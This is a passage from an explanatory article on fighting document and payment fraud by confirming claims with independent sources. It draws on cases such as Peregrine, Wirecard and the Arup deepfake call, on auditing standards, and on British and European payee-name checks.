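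The altered files in the loan-reviewer study would presumably have failed this check, because the fictitious applicants had no accounts or jobs with the issuers. Falsifying the source's own record is possible, but harder than altering a document. To add $1,000 a month to his bank deposits, an applicant needs a friend who will send the money and take it back later. If he reports an extra $12,000 of income on last year's tax return, he may have to pay tax on it. If his brother owns the company, a payroll record is easy to falsify.

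For an identity number, the bank asks the authority that issued it. Australia's Document Verification Service does this for passports and driving licences, and the US Social Security Administration has a similar service for Social Security numbers:

1. The bank reads the name, date of birth and number from the application.
2. It sends them to the service, which compares them with the official record.
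3. The service answers that they match or do not match, without sending the record itself.

A forger who invents a number fails this check, but one who uses a real person's stolen details can pass it. Australian licence checks now also require the card number, which changes when a state replaces the card, so a leaked licence number is less useful to a thief. The bank still has to confirm that the applicant is the person in the record, for instance by comparing their face with the digitally signed photograph on a passport chip.

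| Claim | Who controls the record | How a dishonest claimant might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch on a company card | The bank that issued the card | A friend at the restaurant charges the card for a meal nobody ate. |
| Supplier's new bank details | The supplier | The company calls a number that the fraudster supplied. |
| Monthly salary | The payroll company, bank or tax authority | A friendly employer reports false wages. |
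| Identity number | The authority that issued it | The claimant uses another person's details. |

### Why the channel must be independent

A confirmation is useful only if a false claim is less likely to receive one than a true claim. Suppose a company checks 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The source confirms 98% of true claims and mistakenly confirms 2% of false ones. But some people making false claims control the channel the company uses to reach the source, and they always send back a confirmation, so more than 2% of false claims are confirmed overall.

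| False claimants who control the channel | False claims confirmed | Confirmed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 100 | 0.02% |
| 10% | about 12 of 100 | 0.12% |
| 50% | 51 of 100 | 0.52% |
| All | 100 of 100 | 1.02% |

If a share q of false claimants control the channel and the source mistakenly confirms a share e of the rest, the share of false claims that pass is q + (1 − q)e. This is never lower than q, however accurate the source's records are. In the last row, a confirmed claim is more likely to be false than an unchecked one (1.02% against 1%), because fraudsters who control the channel always answer and honest sources sometimes don't.

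The channel therefore has to be independent of the person who submitted the document. That person can gain control of it in several places:

- the record, if he can add false entries to it
- the address, if the checker takes a telephone number or website from the document
- the messages, if he can read or change them on the way
- the person who answers, if he chose, bribed or is impersonating that person

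AI makes the last of these easier, since a fraudster can now imitate a voice or a face. But he still has to get the checker to speak to him. If a clerk dials the supplier's number from the company's own records, the call reaches the supplier rather than the fraudster, so a cloned voice doesn't help him.

### Confirmations that fraudsters controlled

According to MPR News' *Prosecutor* (2012), Russell Wasendorf, the owner of the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, opened a post office box in the name of US Bank in 2006 and printed its address on the bank statements he forged. When auditors sent confirmation forms to the box, he filled them in himself.

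The auditor could have found the bank's real address independently. The American futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and name the recipient. She posted the request herself, but it went to Wasendorf's post office box, and he returned the form with the forged signature of a bank employee. The company's 2011 accounts overstated its funds by more than $215 million.

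Confirmation through a different channel ended the fraud. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* reports that Wasendorf resisted an electronic confirmation service until the firm's regulator insisted. By the day after he gave in, he had confessed in a note. He was later sentenced to 50 years in prison. The fraud predated today's image generators by more than a decade. A better detector for forged statements might have caught him sooner, but a letter to the bank's real address would have done so too.

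Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that trustees held €1.9 billion for it in bank accounts in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone several years without confirming the balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The trustee was formally a third party, but it was part of the arrangement that EY was supposed to test.

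Wirecard later said that the money was at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks told the auditors that the account documents were false, and the governor of the country's central bank said none of the money had entered the Philippine financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020, a week after announcing that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. EY described the case as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. Wirecard did try hard to deceive its auditors, but that does not explain why they accepted a trustee's screenshots when they could have asked the bank.

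Fraudsters can also control a supplier's messages. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes criminals who intercept emails or take over an email account, then pose as the supplier and say its bank details have changed. The invoice may be genuine apart from the account number, and the message may come from the supplier's real address. An accounts clerk who replies to ask whether the change is correct will hear from the criminal. British businesses lost £28 million in 1,217 such cases in 2025, or about £23,000 per case.

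An employee of the engineering firm Arup fell for a more elaborate deception in Hong Kong in early 2024. He received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with what seemed to be the officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the others on the call were deepfakes. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and learned of the fraud only when he contacted head office.

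The fraudsters arranged the video call that seemed to confirm the message, so it was not an independent check. Because they controlled the call, seeing several familiar faces on it was no better evidence than seeing one. If the employee had called the chief financial officer on a number from Arup's own directory, he would probably have discovered the fraud before he paid, even without recognizing that the faces were fake.

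### What auditing standards require

Since 1939, American auditors have had to confirm what customers owe a company. The accounting profession adopted the rule after McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, reported fictitious inventories and customer debts that its auditors failed to detect.

AS 2310, the current American standard on confirmation (PCAOB, 2023), covers most of the ways a fraudster could take control of the exchange between an auditor and a third party. The auditor must choose what to confirm, send the request directly to a knowledgeable third party, and receive the reply directly. The auditor must also make sure the request is correctly addressed, which is the step that failed at Peregrine, and consider any information that casts doubt on the third party's objectivity. This last requirement would have been relevant to Wirecard's trustee, but the standard did not apply to that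 audit.

AS 2310 also lists signs that someone has intercepted a reply, such as a different return address or a missing signature. These signs alone would not have exposed Wasendorf, because his reply came from the address on the request and had a signature. An auditor who uses an electronic service to send requests and receive replies has to test its controls and find out whether the audited company could override them.

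The reliability of a confirmation also depends on how the auditor asks for it. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank whether it is correct, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may provide more reliable evidence but get fewer replies, because it takes the recipient more work. It also says that a request that needs a reply only if the recipient disagrees does not provide enough evidence by itself. A recipient who doesn't reply may never have opened the letter.

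For money held at a bank, the auditor must obtain confirmation or look directly at the bank's own information. For customers' debts, she can use other evidence, such as later payments or shipping documents, if experience suggests that customers will not reply to a confirmation request. Some of that evidence may come through the audited company, which makes it weaker. According to the PCAOB, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the standard on 1 December 2023, and it applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

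Most countries outside the United States use or adapt the international auditing standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The board's revised fraud standard, *ISA 240 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2025), applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it first applies to the audit of 2027.

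IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) says auditors must stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit and must not design their work to favour evidence that supports management. The board also removed wording from the fraud standard that could weaken auditors' scepticism. Ciferi's guide for auditors, *ISA 240 (Revised 2024)*, identifies this wording as the statement that auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The guide adds that the principle remains in ISA 200, the general standard. Auditors therefore still do not have to authenticate every invoice.

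These standards apply to audits of a company's accounts, not to the company's own checks on a $90 lunch claim. An auditor looking for errors large enough to mislead investors may never examine a claim that small.

### Whether fake invoices are an old problem

Some accountants argue that AI-made invoices pose no new problem. A forged invoice still has to match a purchase order and a delivery, and the payment still has to appear in the right account when the company compares its books with its bank statement. A company that makes these checks should reject an invoice for goods it never ordered, however it was forged.

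Thornton and colleagues describe this view but disagree with it. They think the quality and number of AI forgeries could overwhelm existing controls, especially in small businesses that lack the staff to examine every transaction. They also point out that AI can imitate a supplier's usual invoice numbers and write a convincing series of emails to accompany the invoice. A clerk who checks her inbox for supporting evidence may therefore find emails that are also forged.

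The accountants are right about controls that use independent records. A thousand invented emails do not put 40 chairs in the warehouse. Thornton and colleagues are right that many businesses do not apply those controls consistently, and the gaps are fairly predictable:

- **Small claims.** A company may approve a $32 receipt automatically, so nobody compares it with anything.
- **Services.** A consultant's advice doesn't arrive at a warehouse, and the manager who says that she received it may be the only source.
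- **Purchases without an order.** Staff often arrange urgent repairs or subscriptions first and do the paperwork later.
- **Very small firms.** One person may order the goods, receive them and pay the invoice.

Cheap AI forgeries increase attempts to exploit these gaps, because a program can send invoices even to firms that would pay only €80. But when an invoice has no purchase order, the firm can require one or ask the person who supposedly bought the service, which works equally well against AI and handmade forgeries.

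### Payee-name checks in Britain

Confirmation of Payee, a British service, checks the payee's name against the account before a bank transfer. Previously, transfers went to whatever account number the payer entered, even if the name was wrong. Now, if a company tries to pay Hill Furniture using an account number that belongs to John Smith, its bank checks the name with the receiving bank and warns the company that it doesn't match. The receiving bank controls the record, so a forged invoice cannot change the result.

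The British regulator told the six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2020, and they had largely done so by July. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) found that accidental payments to the wrong account became less common. But scams of the types the check could prevent kept increasing during 2020, although the regulator thought they would have increased more without it.

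The check most clearly affected where the stolen money went. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, banks and payment firms that offered the check received less money from these scams, and those without it received more. Firms outside the service came to receive more of these scam payments than the six largest groups, despite being much smaller. This suggests that criminals noticed the check and moved their accounts to avoid it.

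Fewer transfers now go unchecked. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that more than 320 organisations now offer the check, which covers over 99% of transfers on Britain's main instant-payment system and is used more than 2 million times a day.

The table uses UK Finance's figures for scams in which victims authorised the payment. The first row combines the types the regulator expected the check to help with: false invoices and bank details, fake chief executives, and impersonation of banks, police and other organisations. The second row covers fake sales, investments, romances and advance fees.

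| Losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types the name check can help with | £220.3m | £284.2m | £198.1m | £139.3m |
| Other types | £200.5m | £298.8m | £261.5m | £437.2m |

Losses in the first group fell by 37% between 2020 and 2025, while those in the second more than doubled. Invoice scams alone fell from 4,721 cases to 2,305. A name check helps little against a fake investment, because the victim intends to pay the criminal's company and may have its correct name.

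The different trends are consistent with the check working, but they don't prove it. Losses in the first group rose in 2021, the first full year after the six groups introduced the check. Banks also ran publicity campaigns, and since October 2024 they have had to reimburse many victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams over the instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the year after the reimbursement rule took effect than in 2023, and concluded that the rule was a main cause. But invoice losses had already fallen by 27% between 2020 and 2023, before the rule. The evaluation counted scams by the date they happened, whereas UK Finance counts them when banks close the case, so some of the investment losses in the 2025 column come from scams in earlier years.

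Criminals may also have sent more money abroad, where the British check does not apply. Losses on international payments rose from £22.7 million in 2020 to £69.6 million in 2025. Some criminals may have switched methods, but investment fraud could equally have grown for other reasons.

Fraudsters have found ways round the warning. The regulator describes victims whom criminals coached to ignore a "no match", for instance by claiming that a new "safe account" was not yet on the system. Other victims paid into the account of an accomplice whose name did match. Two companies can also share a name. Between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas stole more than $120 million from Google and Facebook using forged invoices. He had registered a Latvian company with the same name as one of their suppliers and opened bank accounts for it, so a name check could have returned a match.

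UK Finance's *Confirmation of Payee* cites a much larger estimate from SurePay, which sells the service. Based on its Dutch checks, SurePay says the service could cut reported fraud by 81%. The British figures don't support an effect that large on fraud as a whole.

### The European check since October 2025

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name belongs to the account. The possible results are match, close match, no match and verification not possible. After a close match, such as "Jon" for "John", the payer sees the name on the account. The payer can still make the payment after a warning.

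Almost 3,000 banks and payment firms had joined the service by February 2026, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Update on the Payments landscape* (2026). Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that the Latvian central bank's system alone handled 57.4 million requests between October and the end of February. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent a wrong transfer. Many of these transfers may have involved typing mistakes, so the survey does not measure fraud.

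The check is missing from many of the payments where a false invoice would do most harm. Businesses often send their bank many transfers in one file, and they can opt out of checks on it. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* shows that in January 2026 clients opted out for 80% of ordinary transfer files and 67% of instant ones on one of its main business channels. A company might do this because one mismatched name could delay hundreds of payments. It may also have checked its suppliers' details earlier. But a criminal who gets a false account number into the supplier database could receive every later payment without a warning.

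There is no good estimate yet of the European check's effect on fraud. Eftsure, which sells payment checks to businesses, says in *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* that the European check has not reduced fraud. The article attributes that message to a manager at EBA Clearing, a European payments company, who called the check a strong start but no "silver bullet". The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that Irish payment fraud rose by 27% that year, to about €179 million. The check operated for only the last 12 weeks of 2025, so the annual total cannot show whether it worked.

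The EU also plans to give banks a stronger reason to make the check reliable. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* (2026) describes new rules, agreed in late 2025, that would extend the check to more transfers and could make firms cover fraud losses when it fails.

### Lenders and income records

The effect of checking source data on loan fraud is harder to measure, because lenders rarely publish how many false applications they reject. American emergency lending during the pandemic provides a rough comparison. The law that expanded disaster loans in March 2020 barred the Small Business Administration (SBA) from requiring applicants' tax returns or official tax transcripts. Congress lifted the ban that December, and the SBA began to use tax records in 2021.

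The SBA estimated in 2023 that 86% of the likely fraud in its pandemic programmes originated in the first nine months. That fits the idea that tax records kept false applications out. But much of the money also went out in those nine months, the estimate covers more than one programme, and the SBA introduced other controls at about the same time as the tax-record checks. The agency also had an interest in showing that its later controls worked. The estimate is stronger evidence that lending without outside checks is dangerous than that checking tax records is enough to prevent fraud.

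Contacting the employer does not always expose a forgery, because some applicants invent the employer as well. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, has published lists of companies in California that appeared on loan applications but might not exist. A lender that calls the number on such an applicant's pay stub may speak to an accomplice who confirms the salary. Looking up the number separately helps, but an invented company can also have a website and a telephone line. Tax records or several months of wage deposits are harder to produce after the fact.

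### Cost, privacy and people without records

A check pays for itself only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. The next table uses invented costs and assumes that each check catches every false claim. The losses are AppZen's average for an AI-made receipt, the average British business loss to invoice scams, and the $20,000 from the earlier lending example.

| Check | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth its cost if at least this many claims are false |
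|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic match with card data | $0.05 | $101 | 1 in 2,020 |
| Call to a restaurant | $10 | $101 | 1 in 10 |
| Call to a supplier about new bank details | £10 | £23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Income record for a loan | $50 | $20,000 | 1 in 400 |

Calling restaurants to check every lunch would waste money at almost any company, but calling suppliers to confirm new bank details costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. The card match is worthwhile because a computer can do it for almost nothing once the data arrives. Much of the cost is staff time, as it is when reviewing a detector's alarms.

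Waiting for confirmation can also cause harm. A supplier may not answer the phone on the day an invoice is due, and a home buyer could lose a house while a former employer looks for an old payroll record. Fraudsters exploit this by claiming that a payment is urgent. A company can reduce the pressure by telling suppliers in advance that it will confirm every change of bank details, so honest suppliers expect the call.

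Source data can also reveal far more than the document it replaces. A lender confirming a monthly salary may receive months of bank transactions that show an applicant's medical bills, religious donations and political subscriptions. A payroll company could instead confirm only that the salary is at least $2,800, just as an identity service returns only "match" or "no match". Large databases of wages and identity numbers also attract thieves. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, which runs a leading American income-verification database, though the data came from its other systems.

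Some honest applicants have no outside record that could confirm their claims. A cleaner paid in cash may have no payroll entry or regular deposits, and a recent immigrant may have no local tax history. About 4% of American households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. If a lender treats "no record found" as a sign of fraud, it will reject these applicants for being poor or new to the country.

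The lender can accept other evidence that the applicant does not control, such as a landlord's rent records or a letter from an employer whose address the lender looked up separately. Each is less reliable than a payroll or tax record, and forgers can also claim to be paid in cash. The lender could make the first loan smaller, which reduces its possible loss without turning honest applicants away.

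### Choosing which claims to confirm

An employer can automatically match receipts to company-card transactions, whatever the amount, and save its detectors and reviewers for receipts that have no card record. Accounting Today's *How to tackle the rise of AI-generated receipts*, an article from an expense-software supplier, says that about 1% of receipts have triggered a warning that AI may have made them. If most of those receipts have a matching card transaction, staff need to question far fewer employees. The article also suggests requiring approval before large purchases, so that a manager knows about the expense before any receipt exists.

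For very small amounts, an employer can sometimes do without the document. A fixed daily meal allowance gives travelling staff the same money whether or not they submit a receipt, so they gain nothing by faking one. Some employees will spend less than the allowance and keep the difference, but the employer knows the cost in advance.

A clerk should call the supplier to confirm any change of bank details, even when the invoice is small. A fraudster could send a €50 invoice to get a new account into the supplier database, then wait for the company to pay €50,000 into that account. The clerk should take the telephone number from the original contract or another older record, because a fraudster who controls the supplier's email could have asked the company to update the supplier's contact details a week earlier.

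Whether to run other checks can depend on the amount at risk and on warning signs. Since 2011, for example, British lenders have been able to ask the tax authority to check the income on a mortgage application they suspect is false. The lender can then base its decision on the tax record instead of a detector's score.

A fixed threshold also lets people avoid confirmation by keeping each fake claim below it. If a company confirms only claims above $100, a dishonest employee can submit several for $95. The company can make this harder by adding up each person's unconfirmed claims over the year and by confirming a random sample of small ones. If it confirms 5% of small claims, someone who submits 20 fakes in a year has a 64% chance of having at least one checked, while someone who submits only two has about a 10% chance.
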